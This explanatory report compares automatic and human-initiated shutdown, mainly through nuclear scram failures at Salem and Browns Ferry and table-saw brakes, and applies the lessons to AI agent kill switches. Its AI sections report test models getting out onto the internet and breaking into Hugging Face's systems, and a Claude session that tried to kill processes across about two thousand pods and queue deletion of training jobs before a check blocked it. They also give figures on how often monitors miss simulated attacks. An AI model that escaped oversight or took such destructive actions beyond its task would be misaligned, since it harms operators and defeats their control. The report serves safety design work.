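# Automatic versus human-initiated shutdown at machine speed

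## Emergency shutdown and the two ways to start it

An emergency shutdown stops a machine or process that has gone wrong and puts it into a safe state, where it can stay without doing further harm. Engineers call this a trip; in a nuclear reactor it is also called a scram. Sensors and logic start an automatic trip without a human decision, while a person starts a manual trip, by pressing a button or pulling a plug. Chemical and nuclear plants have used automatic trips for decades.

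The same choice now comes up for AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a command line, a browser or an account. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got out onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain a way to shut those systems down. Even then, a person or an automatic system would still have to notice the problem and trigger the shutdown in time for it to help.

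### Sensor, decision, final element

The process industry standard IEC 61511, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, divides a shutdown system into sensors, logic solvers and final elements. A sensor measures something that changes when danger is near, such as the pressure in a tank. The logic solver compares the reading with a limit and determines whether to trip the system. The final element carries out the shutdown, such as a valve that closes, a brake, or a relay that opens to cut the current.

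An operator can replace the logic solver without any other change to the system. The operator reads the same gauge, decides whether to shut down, and closes the same valve. Automatic and manual shutdown therefore differ only in who or what makes the decision, and a designer can wire both to one final element so that either can operate it.

In an AI system, the sensor may be a program that reads the agent's commands or a running total of what the agent has spent. The final element can take several forms. Where a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough, according to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. The security specialists IT Brew interviewed prefer to revoke an agent's access to particular resources or issue it credentials that expire on their own. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a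 spending ceiling that takes effect without anyone's approval, a pause that lets a person decide whether the agent continues, and a "pattern breaker" for agents stuck in a loop.

The phrase "kill switch" refers only to the final element of a shutdown, which may be the easy part when a company is stopping its own system. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, said the difficulty is in the decision, because people would have to judge when to shut the system down, possibly before they had all the information.

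### False trips and missed trips

A false trip, also called a spurious trip, is a shutdown when nothing dangerous was happening. A missed trip is a failure to shut down in time when the danger was real. Reducing one tends to raise the other because harmless and dangerous situations can produce similar readings. For example, the pressure in a tank rises before an explosion, but it also rises on a hot afternoon. Lowering the pressure limit that triggers a shutdown catches more real emergencies but causes more false trips, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better information, such as readings from a sensor that separates the two situations more cleanly.

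Anthropic has published figures that clearly show this trade-off in one AI cutoff. In the auto mode of its programming agent, Claude Code, a second AI model inspects the agent's riskier commands before they run and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Commands it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them and may release them.

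| | Harmless commands blocked | Dangerous commands missed, real sessions | Dangerous commands missed, artificial data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Misses could not have fallen, because a stage that can only release blocked commands cannot catch any that the filter let through. How much misses rose is less certain, because the miss figures for real sessions are based on only 52 dangerous commands, while the false-block figures are based on 10,000 commands.

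A false-block rate of 8.5% is too high when an agent runs many commands, even though a false block usually means only one retry by another route. Auto mode stops the agent and calls for a person after twenty blocks in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 inspected commands on average at 8.5%, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

Stopping a whole system is far more disruptive than a retry. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations and workflows around the world, and IT Brew makes the same point about critical services that rely on a model. Missed trips are also not rare. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from monitoring an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring missed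 twenty attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only on some trials, so the same attack may set off the alarm on one attempt but not on another. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary misbehaviour gets through.

### Time available and time required

Even a correct decision is worthless if it comes late. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more. The time required is the sum of six stages:

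| Stage | Worker at a saw | Engineer on call for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Feels the blade | Monitoring program flags a command |
| Notify | No delay | Alert reaches a screen and someone looks at it |
| Diagnose | Hardly any delay | Engineer works out whether the alert is genuine |
| Decide | Hardly any delay | Engineer weighs the danger against the disruption |
| Act | Hand moves to the stop button | Engineer revokes credentials or cuts a connection |
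| Take effect | Blade coasts to rest | Running jobs end; messages already sent may still go through |

A shutdown arrangement works only if it takes less time than is available. Time is counted from the first detectable sign, even if nothing has detected it yet, so a slow sensor leaves less time for the later stages.

On a table saw, a motor-driven blade sticks up through a flat table and the worker pushes the wood into it. Some models have an automatic brake. According to ENR, the saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade, and skin, which conducts better than dry wood, changes the signal and triggers the brake. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) proposed requiring every table saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe, standing in for a finger, moves into the blade at one metre per second.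 The limit was chosen because cuts deeper than about 4 millimetres from the surface of the skin tend to need serious treatment, and the probe lacks the outermost half millimetre.

The test allows 3.5 milliseconds, the time a finger moving at one metre per second takes to cover 3.5 millimetres. Real hands probably move more slowly. The commission cites data suggesting that speeds in accidents are unlikely to exceed 0.368 metres per second, which would allow about 9.5 milliseconds. When its staff ran the test at full speed on a compact saw with a brake, the cut stayed under the limit, so the whole sequence from detection to effect took only a few milliseconds.

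If a worker has to stop the saw instead, we can generously assume that they press the stop button only a tenth of a second after touching the blade. At 0.368 metres per second, the hand has by then moved 37 millimetres, more than ten times the permitted cut. The button also only switches off the motor. The commission mentions that people get hurt brushing debris off the table while the blade is still spinning after shutoff.

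The figure for hand speed comes from Stephen Gass, the founder of SawStop, which makes such brakes, so the commission got it from an interested party. SawStop also supplied the record of more than 7,000 brake activations without a severe injury. The comparison would hold even if both were quite inaccurate, because the worker is too slow by a factor of ten or more. *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, puts the cost of each activation, including a false one, at $60 to $80 for a new blade plus at least $95 for a new brake cartridge. That is a small expense compared with the loss of a finger. The brake itself adds more to the price of a saw, and the commission expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price. It withdrew the proposal without issuing a rule (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2025). The stop button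 is still useful for a jammed board or a smell of burning, when the worker has seconds or minutes to act.

For AI systems, figures on how long people need are scarce. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI told Congress in September 2026 that its researchers and security engineers get 30 minutes to verify whether an alert is legitimate. If the account is right, checking the alert alone may take half an hour. OpenAI also reportedly said it was building toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

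Automation shortens the middle stages of a shutdown, in which people notice an alert, understand it and decide what to do. It does much less to shorten the first and last stages, so a faster decision will not be enough if the last stage is the slow one. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that an agent may already have sent a payment instruction to another system, and stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

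### Approving, watching and reviewing

Three features of AI agents make it hard to fit in the human stages of a shutdown. First, agents can act faster than people can review their actions, a danger that CyberMaterial draws from joint guidance by the cyber agencies of the UK and four allied countries. Second, one person may run several agents at once. An engineer Anthropic interviewed for *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions going at the same time. Third, agents can work overnight. Nuro, one of the companies described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), leaves research agents running overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning.

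A single command can also do all the damage. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small units of computing work, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automatic check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person who noticed them afterwards would have been too late to prevent most of the damage.

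People can stand in three different positions toward such an agent. The names for them vary somewhat from vendor to vendor.

**Approving each action** is the strict form of keeping a human in the loop. A person must approve or start an action before it happens, and Lumenova AI (2025) describes that person as directly responsible for verifying what the AI decides. A slow answer therefore delays work but doesn't reduce safety. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the person's attention. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

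This is a company's study of its own product. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and the comparison counts only the times a check failed to trip, so a check that blocked everything would score perfectly. But the pattern fits ordinary use, in which people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39% of its proposed plans, which suggests that approval works better when requests are few and each one is worth reading. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions in high-stakes changes to production systems.

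A person who is "on the loop" watches the agent and can stop it, but the agent keeps acting until they intervene. Users drift toward this role as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without review and interrupt more often. That is a reasonable way to handle mistakes that develop over minutes while someone is watching. In low-latency settings, however, the software company SAS (2025) argues that people cannot react quickly enough for meaningful oversight. At night, there may also be no one watching.

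People can also review an agent's output after it has finished, which Red Hat, another software company, calls "human-behind-the-loop". Reviewers face no time pressure and can improve the next run or undo whatever is reversible, but they cannot trigger a shutdown.

Auto mode combines all of these. It blocks single commands automatically and calls in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a screen on which to ask a person, auto mode ends the process instead.

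### The decisions in order

Anyone designing or evaluating a shutdown arrangement for an AI system faces these decisions in roughly this order. The early answers can make many of the later decisions unnecessary, for example when people have a day to respond and need only an hour.

1. **How long is there?** Name the harm and the earliest signal of it, and estimate the time between them. An agent that drafts a supplier's email leaves longer than one that sends it.
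2. **How long do people need?** Add up all six stages for the people who will really be on duty, nights included, and ask whether anyone may rely on them.
3. **Is an automatic cutoff worth its false trips?** Where people are too slow, compare what the false trips would cost with the harm that the cutoff would prevent. If neither a person nor a cutoff will do, the remaining choice is to give the agent less power.
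4. **What should set it off, and how much should it stop?** Choose the limit, the number of sensors that must agree, and whether to block one action, pause the agent or shut everything down.
5. **What happens if the shutdown system itself fails?** A dead monitor or a broken connection can leave the agent running unwatched, or it can stop the agent.
6. **What stays with people?** Someone has to handle the slow and ambiguous cases and decide on restarting. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports, wants organisations to settle before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it.
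7. **Does the stop work, and how long does it take?** Only a timed test covers the last stage, including jobs and instructions that have already left the agent's hands.
8. **What does the law require?** Legal duties may demand a shutdown capability, or a person with authority over it, whatever the earlier answers were.

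## How nuclear plants pair automatic scram with a manual trip

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. If the water in the steam generator runs low, the reactor is losing its means of removing heat, so a low level trips the reactor automatically. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, this automatic trip failed twice within four days in February 1983, and both times the operators stopped the reactor by hand.

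### One scram, step by step

A trip on low water level runs like this:

1. Several sensors measure the level in each steam generator, so the plant does not depend on any one of them.
2. For each sensor, an electronic switch (a "bistable") compares the reading with a fixed limit, the setpoint, and changes state when the level falls below it.
3. Logic circuits count the bistables that have changed state and demand a trip once enough of them agree.
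4. The logic cuts the current to a coil in each of two circuit breakers. Without current, the coil lets go of a latch and the breaker opens.
5. The control rods lose the electric current that was holding them up. They drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going.

Salem had two independent sets of this equipment, or trains, each ending in its own breaker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis of both failures, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, describes the breakers as wired in series, one after the other on the same line. Opening either one therefore cuts the current to all the rods and shuts down the reactor.

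Safety analysts divide the time a scram takes into two parts. *Accident Analyses*, a chapter of one plant's safety report, lists in its contents the delay between reaching a trip point and tripping separately from the way the rods travel into the core. An operator who trips the reactor manually can replace only what happens before the breakers open, and doesn't make the rods fall faster.

A bistable resets itself when the reading recovers, so a very brief dip in level can end during the delay before either breaker opens. The control room then gets an alarm but the reactor does not trip, which makes it harder for operators to judge whether an automatic trip has failed.

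### What the rules require, and where the switch joins

In the US, Criterion 20 in Appendix A of 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulation on licensing reactors, requires a protection system that starts the shutdown automatically. The system must act early enough to keep the fuel within its design limits during disturbances expected in the plant's lifetime. The review plan that NRC staff use to check reactor trip systems describes their purpose in nearly the same terms.

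The requirement for a manual trip comes from IEEE 603, an engineering standard. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* explains that the agency incorporated the 1991 edition into its regulations by reference. According to a draft NRC guide, operators in the control room must be able to manually start every automatic protective action in each division, meaning each independent set of equipment. They must also have the controls they need to keep the plant safe afterwards.

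An earlier standard, IEEE 279, was more explicit about the wiring. According to a guide by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC, no single failure may prevent the protective action, and manual initiation must depend on a minimum of equipment. If the manual switch sent its request through the same logic circuits as the sensors, it would fail whenever the logic failed, which is when the operators would need it.

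Designers therefore connect the switch as close to the breakers as they can. Each Salem breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage trip was the coil that released the latch when it lost current, and the shunt trip opened the breaker when it received current. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) describes some plants where the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage trip, while the manual switch operated both. An operator at such a plant could shut down the reactor without relying on the sensors, the bistables, the logic or the undervoltage trip, but still needed at least one breaker to open and the rods to fall.

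AI developers face the same wiring question. If the stop button on an engineer's dashboard sends its request to the monitoring program that also runs the automatic cutoff, a crash of that program disables both. A button that sends its request directly to the service issuing the agent's credentials would still work.

### Salem, February 1983

On 22 February, Salem 1 was starting up and had reached 20% power when part of its electrical system lost power during a changeover. The water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, the operators tripped the reactor manually because they could see the levels dropping.

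The utility investigated why its operators had needed to trip the reactor but did not notice that the automatic trip had failed just before. It then restarted the reactor. On 25 February, at 12% power, the steam generator level ran low again, and neither breaker opened. This time the operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds after the automatic signal, according to the utility's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). The NRC's bulletin rounds the delay to about 30 seconds.

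An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the utility to re-examine the computer printout from 22 February. Dircks (1983) told the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Status Report* that the utility recognised the earlier failure only after this re-examination. By then it had spent three days running, or preparing to run, a reactor whose automatic trip did not work.

The manual trip had hidden the fault. Operators acted three seconds after the automatic signal failed, and the reactor shut down as it should have, so anyone who checked only whether it had stopped would have found nothing wrong. Someone had to compare the times in the record and work out which signal had opened the breakers to find the failure. The same could easily happen with an AI agent if an engineer revokes its access moments after an automatic cutoff should have done so.

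In both events the undervoltage trips had stuck. NRC staff found wear, dirt and poor lubrication, and thought wear from frequent use was the most probable cause. The utility had had warnings from Salem 2, the neighbouring reactor, where a breaker failed a test in August 1982. The NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* recounts that on 6 January 1983 one of Salem 2's breakers stuck during a real trip from 46% power, and the other opened and shut the reactor down. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage trips on Salem 1, supervised by a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse. Both Salem 1 breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later.

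Routine tests had not revealed the problem either. The utility operated the breakers every week using the shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not use. This confirmed that the breakers could open but did not test whether an automatic signal would open them. The utility tested each breaker through the undervoltage trip only once every two months.

The shunt trip did work, but Salem's safety analysts had not relied on it in their analysis, and NRC regulations did not require it to meet the standards for safety equipment.

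An NRC task force published its findings on what Salem meant for other plants as NUREG-1000. The agency then used them to set requirements for every US reactor operator in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (July 1983). Operators had to have a programme for establishing, before restarting after any unscheduled shutdown, what had caused it and whether the safety equipment had worked. Plants with trip breakers like Salem's also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip and, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*, test the two ways of opening the breaker independently.

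Connecting the shunt trip to the automatic signal strengthened the automatic path. That signal now reaches every device in the breaker that the manual switch reaches, so the manual path is less distinctive, although it still bypasses the sensors and the logic.

### What the manual trip was worth

The NRC's later analysis of the two events contains enough numbers to show how much each layer of protection contributed. The analysts assumed that a train, which they treated as mainly its breaker, fails about 1.5 times in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both trains would fail together about twice in a million demands. But breakers of the same design with the same maintenance tend to fail for the same reasons, so the analysts put the chance that the second fails when the first has failed at 19%:

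0.0015 × 0.19 ≈ 0.00028

That is nearly three failures in 10,000 demands, more than a hundred times the rate for breakers that fail independently, so adding a second identical breaker helped much less than one might expect.

The analysts assumed a default 10% chance that nobody trips the reactor by hand after the automatic trip has failed. Multiplying this by the chance that the automatic trip fails gives about three demands in 100,000 on which neither the automatic system nor the operators start the trip. If the 10% is right, the manual trip cuts the risk tenfold. The analysts did not derive that figure from the events at Salem, and they kept it even though the operators there had succeeded both times.

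Given that the automatic trip had failed, the analysts put the chance of core damage in each event at 0.0023, or about 1 in 430. Without any manual trip, the same model would give roughly 1 in 43. Both figures are probably too high for Salem because, as the analysts acknowledged, the model assumed more demanding conditions than a reactor at 12% power may have faced.

We also can't treat the three seconds on 22 February as a human reaction time. The operators were responding to water levels they had already seen falling, and the three seconds are counted only from when the breakers failed to open. The 25 seconds on 25 February may be more typical, but that is a single case.

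NRC staff looked at the most demanding case of a failed trip for Salem, a complete loss of the water supply to the steam generators. If someone tripped the turbine within about a minute and a half, the pressure in the reactor would stay within design limits even with the reactor still running. A crew that responded as quickly as the one on 25 February might well act in time. Its margin would be smaller than the difference between a minute and a half and that crew's 25 seconds, though, because the minute and a half starts with the loss of water and the 25 seconds started later, with the trip signal.

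The NRC also required the utility to tell operators to trip the reactor manually as soon as they had positive indication that the protection system was demanding a trip, without first evaluating the state of the plant. Under the old procedure, operators tripped the reactor if they saw that power had stayed high or that the rods had not gone in. The procedure did not tell them to act on the alarm that announced a trip demand, and they generally did not. The change nearly removes diagnosis and decision, two of the six stages in the time required.

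Acting sooner causes some false trips. The alarm stays lit after a brief dip in level has passed, so an operator who relies on the alarm alone may trip a reactor that no longer needs it. NRC staff expected such cases to be about as rare as failures of the trip system itself and accepted them. The utility's revised procedure also had operators check the bistable lights, which go out when the reading recovers.

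If the manual switch did not work, the procedure gave the operators further steps, all from the main control board:

| Operator's action, in order | What it still depends on |
|---|---|
| Turn one manual trip switch, then the other | At least one trip breaker opening, and the rods falling |
| Press the pushbutton for each trip breaker | The same breakers, through their own control circuits, and the rods |
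| Trip the turbine | No part of the reactor trip system, but this only limits the pressure |
| Cut the supply to the machines that power the rod drives | The rods, but not the trip breakers |
| Start safety injection, which pumps water containing boron into the reactor | Neither the trip breakers nor the rods |

The list starts with the quickest complete shutdown and moves toward actions that share less with the failed equipment. Each failed attempt uses up some of the available time. At least one operator had doubts about the sequence, because tripping the turbine while the reactor is running removes a path for the reactor's heat. The NRC told the utility to review the reasons for the sequence.

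### The rule on failure to scram

Engineers call the situation at Salem an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. The NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (10 CFR 50.62) defines it as a disturbance that a plant can expect in its lifetime, followed by a failure of the reactor trip. The 1984 rule covers all commercial light-water reactors except those permanently shut down. Salem influenced the rule, but an NRC task force had already been working on it since July 1982. The task force on Salem helped with the draft, according to the NRC's *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*.

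Every pressurised water reactor must have additional equipment that differs in design from the reactor trip system, all the way from the sensor's output to the device that carries out the action. When a trip appears to have failed, this equipment automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and trips the turbine. These actions are meant to keep the plant within safe limits while the reactor is still running, giving the operators more time to shut it down. The equipment does not have to make the control rods fall.

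The requirement for a different design addresses the problem with the 19%. Two identical breakers can stick for the same reason, but equipment of another make and type is less likely to fail with them. At pressurised water reactors such as Salem, the additional equipment must also start automatically. Although Salem's operators had just rescued the plant twice, the NRC chose to back up one automatic system with another and keep the operators as a further layer. Raughley and Lanik, of the NRC's research office, later compared the rule's results with the agency's stated expectations and concluded that the rule had reduced the risk. They were assessing their own agency's rule, but those expectations gave them something to measure it against.

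### Browns Ferry, where the switch worked and the rods did not

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama tripped the reactor manually as a normal step in a planned shutdown for repairs. The switch and the signal worked, but 76 of the reactor's 185 control rods failed to go in fully, all of them on the east side of the core. The NRC (1980) reported this to other plants within a week.

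Browns Ferry is a boiling water reactor, in which water pressure drives the rods up into the core from below. The water they displace flows into a normally empty pipe system called the scram discharge volume. Some water had already collected on the east side of that system. The NRC's *Issue 41* explains that this left too little room for the water coming out of the rod drives, which kept the rods from going all the way in.

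The operators drained the system briefly and tried again. All the stuck rods moved, but 59 still stopped short. Every rod was in only after a third manual scram and then an automatic one. The automatic scram came after draining had made more room, so its success isn't evidence that an automatic signal would have worked better at the start.

A second way of starting the trip made no difference here because the fault lay in the final element, which both ways share. A second way of stopping the reaction helps in such a case. For boiling water reactors, 10 CFR 50.62 requires a system that can inject a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons regardless of the control rods' position.

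Salem and Browns Ferry show the uses and limits of a manual trip. It can work despite failures of sensors, logic and, with the right wiring, part of the breaker. But it cannot free a blocked rod, and it helps only if a person can act in time, which analysts may assume only under strict conditions. For an AI agent, a manual stop is a good safeguard against a monitor that misses something or crashes. However, revoking the agent's credentials, whether automatically or manually, will not end jobs it has already started that run under other credentials.

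## When an operator's action may be counted on

Salem's operators tripped the reactor within 3 seconds of one failed automatic trip and 25 seconds of the other. An engineer designing the plant could not have counted on either action. To get a licence, a plant's owner must show by calculation that the plant can withstand specified accidents, called design-basis events. In that calculation, the operators do nothing until a set time has passed. A human action that the calculation may include after that time is called a credited operator action.

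The delay before an operator's action may be counted on applies only to the calculation. In the control room, operators may act as soon as they see a reason to. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), written for its inspectors, states that operators should be able to start a safety system before the automatic signal does, as long as they cannot cancel a correct automatic action.

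Whether the safety analysis can count on an operator's action determines what the owner has to build. If the reactor needs a pump within ten minutes, and the analysis cannot count on an operator until minute 14, the pump must start automatically. If the pump can wait an hour, a switch and a written procedure may be enough.

### The American standard

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, on when designers may count on an operator's action. The first edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set time tests that the action had to pass. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes how a working group later checked those times against newer industry data. ANS then published a second edition.

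That edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), covers accidents in which the reactor trips automatically. The operators it credits act only after the trip, for example by closing off a leak.

The standard splits the response into intervals. The first runs from the start of the event to the first alarm, the second is for diagnosis, and the third is for the action itself, with at least one minute for each manipulation, such as turning a switch. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, applied the 1994 edition to Korean reactors:

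| Class of event | Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act, with n manipulations | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate frequency | Once in 10 years or more often | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Infrequent | Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Limiting fault | Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

A response to a limiting fault that takes four manipulations would be credited after 20 + 5 + 4 = 29 minutes. Lee and colleagues describe 7, 14 and 26 minutes as the earliest times an action could start, although each total already includes a minute for the manipulation. A late alarm would lengthen all three times.

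Analyses of the same accident can assume very different times before operators act. Lee and colleagues give the example of a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws water out of the reactor's cooling system. In the American design on which the Korean plants were based, this break was classed as infrequent, and the NRC allowed the analysis to count on operator action after 10 minutes. For the Korean plants, it was classed as moderately frequent, but the analysis assumed that nobody acted for 30 minutes. The standard would give 14 minutes for the first classification and 7 for the second. A longer wait matters to the plant's owner because it increases the calculated leak and reduces the margin to the legal limits. Lee and colleagues, who argue that 30 minutes is too cautious, work for a Korean engineering company and so have an interest in the shorter times.

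ANS published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2024. It covers methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the times for manual actions. The 1994 edition was a tool for designers and warned against using its minimum times as actual operator times in procedures or training.

### The 30-minute convention

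In Britain, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically and need no human help for faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. Its current principles also state that nobody should have to intervene for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts.

ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design rule meant to make owners install large enough automatic systems. It didn't derive the figure from an analysis of how long operators need, which would differ from one event and plant to another. The rule rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and not yet sure what has happened.

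Suppose a backup pump must start within 45 minutes of a fault, and the alarm sounds after 2 minutes. The operators need 8 minutes to understand the problem and 3 to start the pump, so they would probably finish by minute 13. The analysis, however, assumes they don't begin to start the pump until 30 minutes after the alarm, so they begin at minute 32 and finish at minute 35. This is ten minutes before the deadline, so their action can be counted on. If the pump had to start by minute 20, the same operators would probably still succeed, but their action could not be counted on in the analysis, and the designer would have to provide an automatic start.

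Regulators disagree about when to start counting the time. ONR's guide counts from when the operators receive the indication, while the association of Western European nuclear regulators counts from the initiating event. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which is out for consultation, keeps the 30 minutes but counts them "from the fault, unless appropriately justified". If an alarm sounded five minutes after the fault, operators would then have 25 minutes instead of 30.

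The rule has exceptions. For work outside the control room, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum. ONR accepts that a crane driver's action might be credited in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane. Owners of existing plants can also argue for earlier credit, but they have to show why automation isn't reasonably practicable.

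### What crews did in a simulator

The NRC commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to collect data for the American standard while it was still a draft. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, put 24 crews from three utilities through ten malfunctions in a simulated control room. A computer recorded when each crew took its first correct action. The draft allowed 5, 10 or 20 minutes before that point, depending on the class of event, and its authors wanted 95% of crews to be within the limit. Five of the ten malfunctions show the range of results:

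| Malfunction | Half the crews had acted by | 95% of crews had acted by | Time in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip | 17 seconds | 54 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Leak in a condenser tube | 75 seconds | 5 min 22 s | 5 minutes |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 3 min 5 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 minutes |
| Failure of a steam relief valve | 89 seconds | 5 min 50 s | 10 minutes |
| Damage to a fuel element | 7 seconds | 22 seconds | 20 minutes |

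The crews met the draft times in eight of the ten malfunctions. The exceptions were the condenser leak and the loss of vacuum. The recorded time for the loss of vacuum makes the crews look slower than they were, because they noticed the problem before any alarm sounded and their response had to be measured from the start of the malfunction.

Response times were not systematically related to the severity of the event, even though the draft gave operators longer for severe and rare events. Crews responded fastest when the indication was unambiguous and the response simple. They were slow when they had to work out which of four condensers was leaking, or when someone had to walk to a back panel to read a temperature recorder. The 1994 edition nevertheless kept the classes based on frequency. Whether that was a mistake could not be determined from the experiment, because only one of the ten malfunctions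 was a limiting fault and only two were infrequent events.

A quick first action didn't guarantee a complete response, since the crews' error rate was above 5% in limited data on omissions. Each time was measured until the first member of a three- or four-person crew acted, and Beare and colleagues warned against applying these times to a person working alone.

### From a time limit to a probability

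Analysts who estimate the risk of an accident need the chance that the operators will fail, but a fixed limit gives only a yes or a no. They use a time-reliability curve instead, which plots the chance that the crew still hasn't diagnosed the problem against the time since the first alarm. The best-known curve comes from NUREG/CR-1278, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Swain and Guttmann (1980) first issued as a draft. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) turned the handbook's methods into a procedure for analysts.

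The simulator results are detailed enough to build a similar curve for the first correct action. Twenty-one crews completed the condenser leak exercise. Their response times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. With the median of 75 seconds and the 95th percentile from the table, the chance that a crew has not acted after t seconds is

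P(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / 75) / 0.89)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Time since the alarm | Crews that had not yet acted | Chance according to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13 of 21 | 60% |
| 2 minutes | 6 of 21 | 30% |
| 5 minutes | 0 of 21 | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 0 of 21 | 1% |
| 20 minutes | 0 of 21 | 0.1% |

If the plant could tolerate this leak for ten minutes, the curve would give about a 1% chance that nobody had acted in time. With only five minutes, the chance would rise to 6%. The average crew acts after little more than a minute, so the risk in both cases comes from the slow crews.

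The bottom rows are the least reliable because the slowest crew acted after 299 seconds, so every figure beyond five minutes depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Twenty-one crews are too few to tell whether the failure rate at 20 minutes is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. A crew that has misunderstood the situation may also keep misunderstanding it, and the true curve would then stop falling.

Later work tried to improve on a single curve. The last report of the Oak Ridge programme, the NRC's *Safety-related operator actions*, combined simulator results with records of real events. Its model predicted how long operators would take to complete the whole task correctly, whereas the earlier experiment had timed only the first correct action. Analysts had adopted several methods by 2006, when the NRC's commissioners asked for a single one, or for guidance on when to use each. *The General Methodology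 of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general method that NRC staff developed in response. The NRC's practical version calculates the chance of an error from the ways people's thinking can fail and the conditions that affect their performance. The NRC has also been collecting data on how much the time for a task varies.

These methods treat time as one of several influences on operators, and ONR likewise tells its inspectors that the time available is never the only influence and may not be the largest. Extra minutes help little if the display is confusing or the procedure is wrong.

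### When a plant replaces an automatic action with a manual one

By 1997 a growing number of US plants were changing their equipment or procedures to rely on operators for actions that were originally automatic. The NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (Information Notice 97-78, 1997) warned plant owners about this practice and described cases in which the time assumed for operators to act was poorly supported.

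At the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota, the owner discovered that an emergency intake could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. It planned to have operators shut off equipment that didn't need cooling, and assumed that an ordinary canal, not built to withstand earthquakes, would keep supplying water for at least an hour while they did so. The NRC took enforcement action.

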